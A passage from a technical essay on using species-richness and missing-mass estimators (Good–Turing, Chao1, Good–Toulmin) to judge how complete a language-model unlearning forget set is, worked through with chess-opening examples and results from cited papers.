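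Biologists have the same trouble when they identify microbes from DNA, because a misread sequence can look like a new species. *Differential richness inference for 16S rRNA marker gene surveys* models how these false species accumulate and affect observed and estimated richness. The simplest remedy is to delete all singletons, but that also deletes the evidence about what is missing. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that of two popular programs for cleaning DNA data, DADA2 removes singletons and Deblur keeps them, so richness estimates can depend on the software. Some singletons are real. In the plankton study *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, keeping singletons created extra clusters for species already found but also revealed a few that the analysis would otherwise have missed.

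A better remedy is to estimate how many singletons are real. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) do this from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times, which they assume are reliable. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* applies their method to insects by deleting the surplus singletons at random. The original formula could give negative numbers when data were sparse. The correction should work for language models if their errors seldom repeat, but a model can make up the same thing many times. The correction also gives only the number of false singletons, so a developer building a forget set would still have to check each item to find out which ones are false.

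Over-merging makes the estimate of missing mass too low. If a program files every obscure opening under "irregular openings", that one variant will appear about fifty times in a thousand draws. There will be no singletons, and the estimated missing mass will be zero. This is the more dangerous mistake for a safety team, because the forget set will look complete when hundreds of variants are missing. False singletons mostly waste effort, as long as the invented items stay out of the training data.

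### What invented items do to the model

If they do get in, they can damage the model. Kim and colleagues compared three self-generated forget sets on the invented authors. For each, they measured the share of items outside the list of facts the model had learned, and how far unlearning raised the loss on facts about other authors from 0.45.

| Forget set | Items outside the known facts | Rise in loss on other authors |
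|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 |

The paper defines the loss as the negative log-probability of the whole correct answer, so a rise of 3.53 means a typical answer becomes about 34 times less likely, while a rise of 0.11 means it becomes about 10% less likely.

The explanation lies in the gradients, the directions in which changes to the parameters raise each loss fastest. For one small step of gradient ascent:

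change in retain loss ≈ step size × (forget gradient · retain gradient)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point the same way. A memorised fact gives a gradient fairly specific to that fact. When a fact is invented, there is nothing specific to remove, so training mostly weakens the model's general ability to answer such questions. In the free-recall set, the gradient from items outside the known facts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the retain gradient, compared with 0.28 for CONFS.

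These comparisons make the link between invented facts and damage look neater than it is. The 54% for CONFS is probably too high, because the judge rejected items that gave only part of a known answer. In the full gradient-ascent runs, the RWKU-style set also did more damage than free recall, perhaps because it was ten times as large. The earlier experiment, in which the team added unseen facts to a fixed forget set, is better evidence that such facts do harm.

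### Twenty items are not twenty draws

Simple estimators treat each item as an independent draw, but twenty theorems listed in one response are not independent. A model seldom repeats itself within a list, and after naming one theorem from algebra it is probably more likely to name another. Li and colleagues counted every requested item as a draw, which turned 30,000 responses into 600,000 draws.

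The data show that items in the same list are not independent. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem exactly 30,000 times in 30,000 responses, presumably once in each. If every item had been an independent draw with a one-in-twenty chance of being that theorem, about 36% of the lists would have left it out. Treating the items as independent makes the sample look more informative than it is, so any margin of error calculated that way will probably be too narrow.

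The solution is to count responses instead of items. Ecologists similarly collect *incidence data* by recording which species are present in each trap and ignoring the number of individuals. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing, where one test input can exercise many parts of a program.

The table now has a row for each variant and a column for each response, with a 1 if the response contains the variant and a 0 if it doesn't. Q1 is the number of variants found in exactly one response, and Q2 is the number found in exactly two. An estimator called Chao2 then gives a lower bound on the richness:

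estimated richness = variants seen + Q1² / (2 × Q2)

If Q2 is zero, Q1 × (Q1 − 1) / 2 replaces the last term. Suppose 100 responses each list twenty different openings, and 60 distinct openings appear across all of them, with Q1 = 12 and Q2 = 6. The estimate is 60 + 144/12 = 72, so at least twelve openings are probably still missing. The chance that the next listed opening is new is roughly Q1 divided by the total number of 1s in the table, or 12/2,000 = 0.6% in this example. Each additional response should add about 12/100 new openings on average, or about one for every eight responses.

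Counting by response also keeps synonyms within a single answer from inflating the count. In KnowSum's disease count, a name given with two of its synonyms adds three to that disease's total. A disease that only one response mentions could then look like one the model had produced three times, which would lower f1. Incidence data counts the disease once for that response, so it remains a singleton.

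Responses can depend on each other. Spangher and colleagues pooled instructions from several runs and estimated a total of 337 for one question-answering benchmark. When they left out one run at a time, the estimate ranged from 159 to 498. If a model writes responses in batches, with each response building on the last, the batch is the independent unit, and a handful of batches is too few for a precise estimate.

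Most of these estimators also assume that each variant's probability stays the same throughout sampling, but using earlier answers to choose later prompts changes those probabilities. Böhme tested the estimators with a program that adapts its inputs as it discovers new behaviour, and found that estimates of the total were often much too low in the first few hours. A developer can use follow-up questions to build the forget set, but the estimates need a separate sample drawn with fixed prompts and settings.

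### Concepts without natural units

Some concepts cannot be divided into countable items. Li and colleagues give proof techniques as an example, since a program cannot easily identify which techniques a proof uses, and a difficult proof may combine several. Kim and colleagues likewise say that procedures and long narratives would need a different treatment from CONFS. Even theorems are only partly countable, because a model may name a theorem without understanding it.

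A developer can count the recognisable choices within a procedure. Nobody could list every way of attacking a castled king in chess, but many attacks use a standard sacrifice, such as the "Greek gift" of a bishop on h7. The developer can record which sacrifices each answer contains and treat these records as incidence data. The result will give some information about missing components, but not about whether the model can combine them into a working attack.

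A developer might also define variants by their effects. Böhme classifies a test input by what it makes the program do, such as the path it takes through the code, and a developer could classify model-written code in the same way. Spangher and colleagues set out to count an instruction only if it reliably changed a model's behaviour. But they report in an appendix that their code added every candidate to the pool, whatever its effect, so they have not really tested this definition. They also accept that tone and persona do not break down into units of this kind.

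That leaves styles, such as the toxic language in Xie and colleagues' experiments. A developer can cluster the samples at several thresholds and have two people independently sort a hundred samples into groups. If they disagree about which texts are the same, or the estimated total changes severalfold between reasonable thresholds, there is no meaningful number of variants to estimate, and it is better to test the unlearned model directly.

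## Estimating how likely the next example is to be new

Once a developer has counted how often each variant appeared, the easiest thing to estimate is the missing mass, the chance that the next draw is new. If p_j is the probability of variant *j*, then

missing mass = sum of p_j over every variant *j* that is absent from the sample

The developer knows none of these probabilities and has no data on the variants in the sum, so the estimate has to come from the variants that did appear, mostly the rarest ones.

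The examples from here on use the same invented data. A developer asks a model 10,000 times to name a chess opening, each time in a separate conversation with the same prompt and settings, so the draws are independent. After the developer merges synonyms, the answers contain 400 different openings.

| Times an opening appeared | Number of openings |
|---|---|
| Once | 60 (f1) |
| Twice | 20 (f2) |
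| Three times | 12 (f3) |
| Four times | 8 (f4) |
| Five times or more | 300 |

### Leaving one draw out

Suppose the developer sets aside one of the 10,000 answers and looks at the other 9,999. The answer would have been new to them only if its opening appears nowhere else, which makes it one of the 60 singletons. If the developer repeats this for every answer in turn, 60 of the 10,000 turn out to be new, so

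estimated missing mass = f1 / n = 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%

This works because the draws are independent and come from the same sampler, so any of them can be treated as the next one. At 0.6%, the developer should expect another new opening after about 167 draws. The formula is called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

The same method works when variants have no clear boundaries between them. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends it to any data with a measure of distance, such as text embeddings. The developer sets a text aside and counts it as new if no other text in the sample is within a chosen distance of it. This avoids sorting the texts into clusters, though the developer still has to choose the distance. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies a related quantity, the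 chance that the next draw resembles something seen exactly once, twice or any other number of times. Its results do not cover the missing mass itself.

Each check compares one answer with 9,999 others, so strictly the estimate is for a sample of 9,999, which misses slightly more than a sample of 10,000. This makes the estimate a little too high on average:

average excess = average total probability of the variants seen exactly once / n

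Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) note in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* that this excess is always positive and always less than 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points here. Leaving out one answer at a time gives an estimate of its size. An answer's opening appears exactly once among the other answers if it appears twice in the full sample. Twenty openings appear twice, which gives 40 such answers out of 10,000, so the openings seen once have a total probability of about 0.4%. Dividing this by 10,000 gives an excess of about 0.00004 percentage points, which the developer can ignore.

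Sixty openings that each appeared once in 10,000 answers would suggest a total probability of 0.6%. The lower figure of 0.4% means that a typical singleton has a probability of about 1 in 15,000, so it would be expected to appear less than once in 10,000 answers.

### How far off the estimate usually is

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate. For large samples it is approximately

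average squared error ≈ (1/n) × [2 f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)]

With the chess counts, this comes to about one in a million. Its square root, the typical error, is about 0.1 percentage points, so the true missing mass is probably between 0.4% and 0.8%, two typical errors either side of the estimate. This range is approximate because the formula uses the average values of f1 and f2 over many samples, and the developer has only one sample.

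Some samplers are harder to estimate than this one. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in the worst case the average squared error is about 0.6/n, which is a typical error of 0.8 points with 10,000 draws. They also show that no estimator can bring the worst case below 0.25/n, or a typical error of 0.5 points.

That leaves some room for improvement, and Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, found a way to use it. They first show that the average missing mass equals a sum that starts with the Good–Turing term:

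average missing mass ≈ f1/n − f2/C(n,2) + f3/C(n,3) − …

Here each f is an average over samples, and C(n,2) is the number of ways to choose two draws from n. The remainder omitted from the sum shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. In the chess example, the second term is 20/49,995,000, the same 0.00004 percentage points as before, so removing the bias this way barely improves the estimate. The error comes mainly from chance variation in f1.

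But the average can be written in many equivalent ways, and each gives a different estimator, some of which vary less. Lee and Böhme search for the formula with the lowest estimated error on the sample, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the formulas and keeps the best. The search takes about seven minutes. On six test distributions with 200 variants each, the average squared error of the estimators it found was 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. They did worse than Good–Turing only on the most skewed distribution with 100 draws, at 103%.

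If the squared error is 80% as large, the typical error is about a tenth smaller, so an error of 0.10 points in the chess example would become 0.09. The gain also shrank as the samples grew, and the chess sample, with 10,000 draws of a few hundred openings, is much larger relative to the number of variants than any of these. If sampling takes little compute, a developer would do better to draw more examples.

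### From an estimate to an upper limit

A safety team may want an upper limit on the missing mass as well as a typical error. A 95% upper limit is calculated so that, in at least 95% of samples, it is no lower than the true missing mass.

The best-known limit comes from a 2003 result by McAllester and Ortiz. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate it for their own purpose, which is to predict from the singletons in a model's training data how often the model will make up facts. With probability at least 1 − γ,

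|missing mass − f1/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is 4.38. With 10,000 draws, the right-hand side is 0.0001 + 2.42 × 0.0209, or about 5.1 percentage points, so the upper limit on the missing mass is about 5.7%, more than nine times the estimate.

The proof adds up three possible errors. The bias is at most 1/n. The missing mass differs from sample to sample, and the proof allows 2.1 points for that. The estimate f1/n also varies, and since replacing a single answer can change f1 by at most 2, an allowance of 3.0 points is enough. None of these steps depends on the value of f1, so the margin would be 5.1 points whether the table had no singletons or 5,000. The margin has to be wide enough for samplers that produce something new half the time, because their estimates vary more.

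The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. It is 16 points with 1,000 draws. Reducing it to one point takes about 257,000 draws, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 26 million.

Limits that take account of the counts can do better. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give one that depends on K, the number of different variants in the sample:

upper limit = f1/n + (1/n) × [√(6 K ln(1/δ)) + 5 ln(1/δ)]

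This limit and a matching lower one hold simultaneously with probability above 1 − 4δ, so 95% confidence requires δ = 0.0125. With K = 400, the margin is 1.2 points, the upper limit is 1.8%, and the lower limit is about 0.1%. The improvement comes from the modest number of different openings. If all 10,000 answers had been different, the margin would have been about 5.3 points.

The formula assumes that the number of draws is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for how many events occur in a fixed time. A developer can meet this condition by picking the number from a Poisson distribution before starting. If the mean is 10,000, the number will usually be between 9,800 and 10,200. Ben-Hamou and colleagues say that a similar method works for a fixed number of draws, but they do not give the result.

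*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) does give a limit for a fixed number of draws. For the chess table, it adds 3.8 percentage points to the estimate, giving an upper limit of 4.4%. Favaro and Naulet describe their constants as somewhat pessimistic because the proof limits the variation in the estimate and in the missing mass separately, instead of directly limiting the difference between them.

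All these limits have to account for the same sample both deciding which variants count as unseen and measuring how likely they are. A developer who can draw more examples can use a separate sample for each purpose. After the first 10,000 draws, the set of unseen openings is fixed, and so is its total probability. Each fresh draw then falls in that set with that probability, so the standard binomial formula gives a limit on it, assuming only that the draws are independent.

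Suppose the developer draws 3,000 more answers and 18 of them name openings absent from the first 10,000. A new opening that comes up twice counts twice. The 95% upper limit on the missing mass is then about 0.9%. This limit still holds if the developer then adds the new openings to the forget set, because doing so only lowers the missing mass.

| Method | Draws | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Ortiz, from Kalai and colleagues | 10,000 | 5.7% |
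| Favaro and Naulet | 10,000 | 4.4% |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues | About 10,000, number picked at random | 1.8% |
| Fresh draws, 18 of 3,000 new | 13,000 | 0.9% |

The fresh draws look like the best choice for most forget sets. They require 30% more sampling in this example, while McAllester and Ortiz's formula would need about 25 times as many draws to reduce its margin to one point.

### Whether the estimate is already an upper bound

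In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, a paper on software testing, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) treat each report from a beta tester as a draw and each bug as a variant. They argue that f1/n is itself a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an unreported bug, which suggests that none of the above is necessary.

One argument for this estimate assumes that every bug seen once comes from an unlimited set of bugs so rare that none ever appears twice. Given the data, the most likely total probability of that set is f1/n. In reality, some of the bugs seen once are ordinary bugs that happened to turn up only once, so f1/n overstates the probability of what remains unseen.

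This is correct on average, apart from the small upward bias that comes from leaving one draw out. But a developer has only one sample, and the number of singletons in it can be low by chance. The paper's simulation of twenty equally common bugs shows how often this happens by comparing the estimate with the true missing mass over many samples.

| Draws | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples where the estimate was at least the true value |
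|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 draws, the supposed upper bound was too low almost half the time. The 89% for 100 draws is no improvement, because all twenty bugs had appeared in about 89% of those samples, so nothing was missing and any estimate would have passed. In the other samples at least one bug was unseen, so the missing mass was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only with five or more singletons, and the average number was 0.6, so it must have failed in nearly every sample with a bug still unseen.

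In the chess example, f1/n will also be too low about half the time, because its bias (0.00004 points) is much smaller than its typical error (0.1 points). It is a good estimate, but a developer who needs an upper limit has to add a margin to it.

### Deciding when to stop

If compute is the only concern, the developer can rely on the estimate alone and stop sampling when another new opening is no longer worth the 167 or so draws it would take to find. But variants that the sampler rarely produces can still matter, since users may ask for them directly.

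If the developer wants to guarantee that the missing mass is below some level, the safest plan is to choose the level, the confidence and the number of draws before sampling, and to calculate the limit once at the end. People tend to keep sampling until the results look good, which can invalidate the guarantee.

A natural rule is to stop after 300 draws in a row with nothing new. If the missing mass were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99 to the power 300, or 4.9%, so the run seems to show with 95% confidence that the missing mass is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of draws.

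But the argument applies to 300 draws chosen in advance, and this developer restarts the count every time a new opening appears. Suppose the missing mass stays at 1% because it is spread over a great many obscure openings. About thirty new ones will appear in 3,000 draws, and after each of them the developer has another 4.9% chance of seeing nothing new for 300 draws. The chance that this happens at least once in thirty runs is 1 − 0.951³⁰, or 78%, so the developer will probably end up making a false claim with 95% confidence. BiForget, Xu and colleagues' method, stops once its average distance between texts settles down. It also checks after every batch, which gives it many chances to stop too soon.

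Confidence limits have the same weakness. A 95% limit is correct in 95% of samples of a fixed size. A developer who recalculates the limit after every 1,000 draws and stops the first time it drops below a target is more likely to stop when f1 happens to be low.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, propose a rule of this kind. They work with incidence data, where each response can contain several variants, and put an upper limit on the probability of the most common variant not yet seen. Sampling stops as soon as the limit falls below a chosen threshold. They write that the confidence level then holds "by construction", but this does not follow when the limit depends on the data, because a guarantee for each sample size separately does not cover a size that the data picked. (Some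 of their limits depend only on the number of responses and the number of possible variants. For those the stopping point is known in advance and the guarantee stands.)

The rules still performed well in Colombi and colleagues' simulations, perhaps because the limits are conservative. At fixed sample sizes, 95% limits were correct almost 100% of the time. Colombi and colleagues also found that rules based on estimated coverage, which ecologists often use, could stop sampling too early, or continue far too long when errors added many false rare species to the data.

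There are two simple ways to check more than once and keep the guarantee. One is to divide the permitted error among the checks. A developer who plans twenty checks can calculate each limit at 99.75% confidence, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. With 10,000 draws, this raises the McAllester and Ortiz limit from 5.7% to 7.2%. If the number of checks is open-ended, the developer can allow a chance of error of 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1) at check *k*, and these chances never add up to more than 5%.

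The other way is to stop for any reason and then run the check with fresh draws. This works because the check measures whatever the first sample left out. The developer has to fix the number of fresh draws beforehand, though, and one who fails the check, samples more and tries again needs to divide the permitted error between the attempts.

### What a table with no singletons proves

If every opening in the table had appeared at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, but the sampler could still have new openings left to produce. An opening with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 draws. If it doesn't appear and all the other openings are common, nothing in the table will show that it was missed. The estimate may also be zero because of processing, since some programs delete singletons as suspected errors.

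After 10,000 draws, the developer can be 95% confident that every unseen opening has a probability below 0.1%, whatever the table looks like. This follows from a version of an argument that Kalai and colleagues use in a proof. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 openings can have a probability of 0.1% or more. The chance of missing a given one of these in 10,000 draws is at most 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.0045%. The chance of missing at least one of them is therefore at most 1,000 times that, or about 4.5%.

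This calculation must change when each response lists several openings, because the openings' probabilities of appearing in a response then add up to more than 1. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible variants is unlimited, no useful limit can depend on the number of responses alone, so the calculation must also include the average number of variants per response. With 1,000 responses that each list twenty openings, the same counting argument shows that every unseen opening appears in less than about 1.1% of responses.

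There can be many unseen variants even when each one is rare. Colombi and colleagues applied their limits to mutations in tumours from a large cancer database. In the four cancers they examined closely, new mutations kept turning up at an almost constant rate as they added patients. Yet the upper limit on how common any unseen mutation could be was below 5% of patients, and close to 1% for breast cancer.

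The absence of singletons also suggests that the very rare openings have a combined probability of less than 0.03%. If they added up to 0.03%, 10,000 draws would contain three of them on average, nearly always as singletons, and there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The McAllester and Ortiz limit, which holds for every possible sampler, is much weaker and would still allow a missing mass of 5.1%.

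With enough draws, a developer can show that the missing mass is small, but not whether it is 0.01% or 0.0001%. Ben-Hamou and colleagues cite a result about samplers with infinitely many variants, each less common than the last by a fixed ratio. For some of these samplers, the probability that the estimate is exactly zero does not shrink to zero as the sample grows, even though some variants always remain unseen. Favaro and Naulet prove that no estimator is guaranteed, for all samplers, to come within even 99% of the true missing mass.

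The true missing mass can be zero even when the forget set is nearly empty. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer to the same prompt every time. If that answer is the Sicilian Defence, 10,000 draws will contain one opening and no singletons, and the next draw will not be new, even though the model can explain hundreds of other openings when asked.

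## Estimating how many variants were never sampled

The estimated missing mass of 0.6% does not tell the developer how many openings are still to be found, because that also depends on how rare they are:

number of unseen variants = missing mass / average probability of an unseen variant

If each unseen opening has a probability of 1 in 15,000, there are 90 of them. At 1 in a million there are 6,000.

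An estimate of only two or three unseen openings is valid only if all openings are equally common, because it assumes that a sample covering 99.4% of the probability also contains 99.4% of the openings.

### A lower bound from the rarest variants

The best-known estimate of the number unseen is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao. It is the Chao2 formula with f1 and f2 in place of Q1 and Q2:

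unseen variants ≈ f1² / (2 × f2) = 60² / 40 = 90

The formula f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)) corrects for bias in small samples and also works when f2 is zero. It gives 3,540/42, or about 84 unseen openings. With the 400 openings already seen, the two versions of the formula give a total richness of between 484 and 490.

Nobody can observe how rare the unseen openings are, so Chao1 uses the singletons to set a limit on how common they are. An opening that appeared once is, on average, more common than one that never appeared. The developer has already worked out that a typical singleton has a probability of about 1 in 15,000. If the unseen openings were equally common, it would take 90 of them to make up 0.6%. They are probably rarer, so there are probably more than 90.

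The algebra is short. Let λ be the number of times an opening should appear in the sample on average, which is its probability times 10,000. If appearances follow a Poisson distribution, then, summing over all openings,

- expected number unseen = Σ e^(−λ)
- expected f1 = Σ λ e^(−λ)
- expected f2 = Σ ½ λ² e^(−λ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ *ab*)² is never more than Σ *a*² × Σ *b*². Setting *a* = e^(−λ/2) and *b* = λe^(−λ/2) gives

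(expected f1)² ≤ (expected number unseen) × 2 × (expected f2)

Dividing both sides by the last two factors gives Chao1, with "at least" in place of "equals". The two sides are equal only when all openings have the same λ, except for openings so common that they hardly affect the sums.

The earlier example, in which a thousand draws left about 452 of 500 equally obscure openings unseen, came close to that case. The expected counts are f1 = 45.2 and f2 = 2.26, and Chao1 gives 452. In practice, f2 has to be a whole number, and an estimate based on a handful of doubletons is very unreliable. With 45 singletons, the formula gives about 1,010 if one opening appears twice and about 250 if four do.

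With 20 doubletons, the estimate is more precise. The usual formula gives the lower bound of 90 a standard error of about 32 and a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 178. But this interval describes only the uncertainty in the lower bound, so the true number of unseen variants could be far above 178.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace the method to studies that catch, mark and release animals to estimate a population, and they also present the result as a lower bound. *Saved in translation?*, which applies Chao1 to surviving copies of medieval French and Dutch texts, argues that a reliable lower bound is better than an inaccurate estimate of the total. Böhme measures the progress of software tests by dividing the number of behaviours found by the estimated total. The chess developer could do the same and get 400/490, or 82%. Because 490 is a lower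 bound, the true share of openings found is probably below 82%.

### How much the choice of formula matters

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compares many alternatives to Chao1. Several need only the first few counts, so the developer can apply them to the same table.

| Estimator | Formula for the number unseen | Unseen openings |
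|---|---|---|
| Observed richness divided by coverage | 400/0.994 − 400 | 2 |
| First-order jackknife | f1 | 60 |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)) | 84 |
| Chao1 | f1² / (2 f2) | 90 |
| Second-order jackknife | 2 f1 − f2 | 100 |
| Lanumteang–Böhning | 3 f1³ f3 / (4 f2³) | 243 |

The last estimate is much higher because it accounts for how quickly probabilities fall among rarer openings. An opening that appeared twice has an average λ of about 1.8 (3 × f3/f2), and one that appeared once has an average of about 0.67 (2 × f2/f1), which is 2.7 times lower. Lanumteang and Böhning's formula assumes that λ falls by the same factor again for openings that never appeared. Their average λ would then be about 0.25, or a probability of 1 in 40,000 each, and 243 such openings would make up 0.6%. The chess table suggests that probabilities vary a lot, so I find 243 at least as believable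 as 90.

Schmitz and Rahmann tested the estimators on nine simulated populations, each with 10,000 species. Simple methods based on singletons gave good lower bounds for several populations, but tended to fall well short when the species differed greatly in abundance and the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the individuals. Language model output probably resembles the uneven populations, since a few famous items appear constantly and many others hardly at all.

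### Why no sample gives an upper limit

A safety team would prefer to know the largest number of variants that could be missing, but no formula can calculate this from the counts alone.

Suppose someone adds a million obscure openings to the chess sampler, with a combined probability of one in a million. In 99% of samples of 10,000 draws, none of them will appear, so the developer will see what the original sampler would have produced. Any formula will then return the same upper limit as before, although the richness has risen by a million. If that limit is above a million, a billion extra openings could share the same probability and exceed it.

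Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) make the same point in *Estimating the number of unseen species* and note that theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that no variant is rarer than some known probability. That assumption is hard to defend for a language model. Without truncation, the model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce the name of any opening, including ones it knows nothing about. Richness is therefore hardly worth estimating for a model sampled this way.

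An upper limit therefore has to come from outside the sample. A complete catalogue provides one, because a model cannot name more catalogued openings than the catalogue contains. Without a catalogue, the developer has to assume a shape for the distribution of rare variants, and the accuracy of the limit depends on that assumption. *A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy* took this approach to estimate how many distinct viral sequences patients carried, using Chao1 for the lower end of the range and a parametric model for the upper end.

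### Predicting what more sampling would find

We can get a better estimate of how many new openings another 10,000 draws would reveal than of how many were never sampled. Openings with a probability of one in a trillion don't matter for this narrower question, because they almost certainly won't appear in those draws either.

In the 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet wanted to know how many new butterfly species he would catch in another two years of trapping in Malaya. In the previous two years he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The statistician R. A. Fisher gave an answer, which I. J. Good and George Toulmin improved in 1956. Their method alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

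For a further *t* times as many draws as before, the Good–Toulmin formula is

new variants ≈ t f1 − t² f2 + t³ f3 − t⁴ f4 + …

An opening is new in the second sample if it was absent from the first, which has probability e^(−λ), and then appears, which has probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Writing the second probability as a power series gives

e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …)

The sum of e^(−λ)λ over all openings is the expected f1, the sum of e^(−λ)λ²/2 is the expected f2, and so on. The formula is therefore right on average for any sampler, no matter how rare its variants are.

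The chess table groups together everything that appeared five times or more, so the developer can calculate only the first four terms. For *t* = 1 they give 60 − 20 + 12 − 8 = 44. A smoothed version avoids the need for the rest. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted introduced it in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. It multiplies the term for variants seen *i* times by the probability of getting at least *i* heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + *t*). With *t* = 1 and *k* = 4, the coin is fair and the weights are 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16:

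60 × 15/16 − 20 × 11/16 + 12 × 5/16 − 8 × 1/16 ≈ 46

So the developer should expect another 10,000 draws to reveal about 46 openings. That is roughly half of the 90 in Chao1's lower bound.

Statisticians had no well-founded margin of error for such predictions until Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, supplied one for *t* up to 1. The variance of the unsmoothed prediction is approximately

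predicted number of new variants + sum of t^(2 × times seen) over all variants seen

At *t* = 1, every opening seen adds 1 to the variance, so the variance is about 445 and the 95% margin is about ±41. At *t* = ½, the common openings add almost nothing to the variance, and the prediction for 5,000 further draws is 26, give or take 13.

The margin at *t* = 1 is so wide because even the Sicilian Defence adds or subtracts one, depending on whether it came up an odd or even number of times. Smoothing removes this noise. Eriksson's similar formula for smoothed predictions gives a margin of only about 20 on the prediction of 46, but it leaves out the bias that smoothing introduces.

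The unsmoothed prediction is still right on average when each response lists several openings, but its error can grow. Under Eriksson's bounds, the typical error for lists of twenty can be up to about six times as large. Eriksson expects the increase to be negligible in most real data, because it becomes large only when many pairs of variants almost always appear together.

### Why long-range predictions fail

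The Good–Toulmin formula becomes unreliable when *t* is above 1. For 30,000 further draws, *t* is 3, and the first four terms are 180 − 180 + 324 − 648, which gives an estimate of −324 new openings. The later terms are even larger, since an opening that appeared ten times counts for 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The formula is still right on average, but the estimate from a single sample can be wrong by a huge amount.

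Cutting the formula off after a fixed number of terms reduces the noise but creates a large bias. Orlitsky and colleagues show that smoothing amounts to picking the cut-off at random and averaging the results. Adding one more term usually flips the sign of the bias, so the errors of different cut-offs largely cancel.

They prove that smoothed estimators can predict as far as *t* proportional to log *n*, and that no method can go further for every possible sampler. The result does not give the constant of proportionality, so it does not establish that *t* = 9 is safe when *n* = 10,000, even though the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, halving the worst-case error takes 2^(t+1) times as many draws, which is 4 times as many at *t* = 1, 16 times at *t* = 3 and about 1,000 times at *t* =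 9.

To predict further, the developer has to assume something about the rare variants. A common choice is a power law, under which the number of variants more common than *x* grows like *x*^(−α) as *x* shrinks. Favaro and Naulet study this case in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021). Eriksson recommends a simple way to estimate the exponent, α = f1 / variants seen, which gives

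new variants ≈ variants seen × ((1 + t)^α − 1)

For the chess table α is 60/400, or 0.15. The two methods then give these predictions:

| Further draws | Smoothed, *k* = 4 | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (*t* = 1) | 46 | 44 |
| 100,000 (*t* = 10) | 131 | 173 |
| 1,000,000 (*t* = 100) | 157 | 399 |

They agree well at *t* = 1, where a developer could feasibly check them. At *t* = 100 they differ by a factor of 2.5, and the original 10,000 draws are not enough to determine which is closer to the true value.

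If the power law is right, brute-force sampling is a poor way to complete a forget set. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that the number of draws needed to find *D* distinct items from such a distribution is proportional to *D*^(1/α), in the notation used here. With α = 0.15, finding twice as many openings takes about a hundred times as many draws.

### KnowSum's estimates for theorems and diseases

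The most thorough use of these methods on language models is KnowSum, by Li and colleagues. They sent nine models a prompt asking for twenty theorems, 30,000 times each, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation. The prompt told the models to "aim for variety" and include lesser-known theorems. They sent a second prompt 3,000 times, telling the model to act as a biomedical expert and list fifty diseases with their Disease Ontology identifiers.

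After checking and merging the names, they applied the smoothed formula with *t* = 100, using whichever *k* of 6, 8 and 10 worked best on held-out data. The estimated total is the number seen plus the number of new ones predicted from a hundred times as much further sampling.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
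| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

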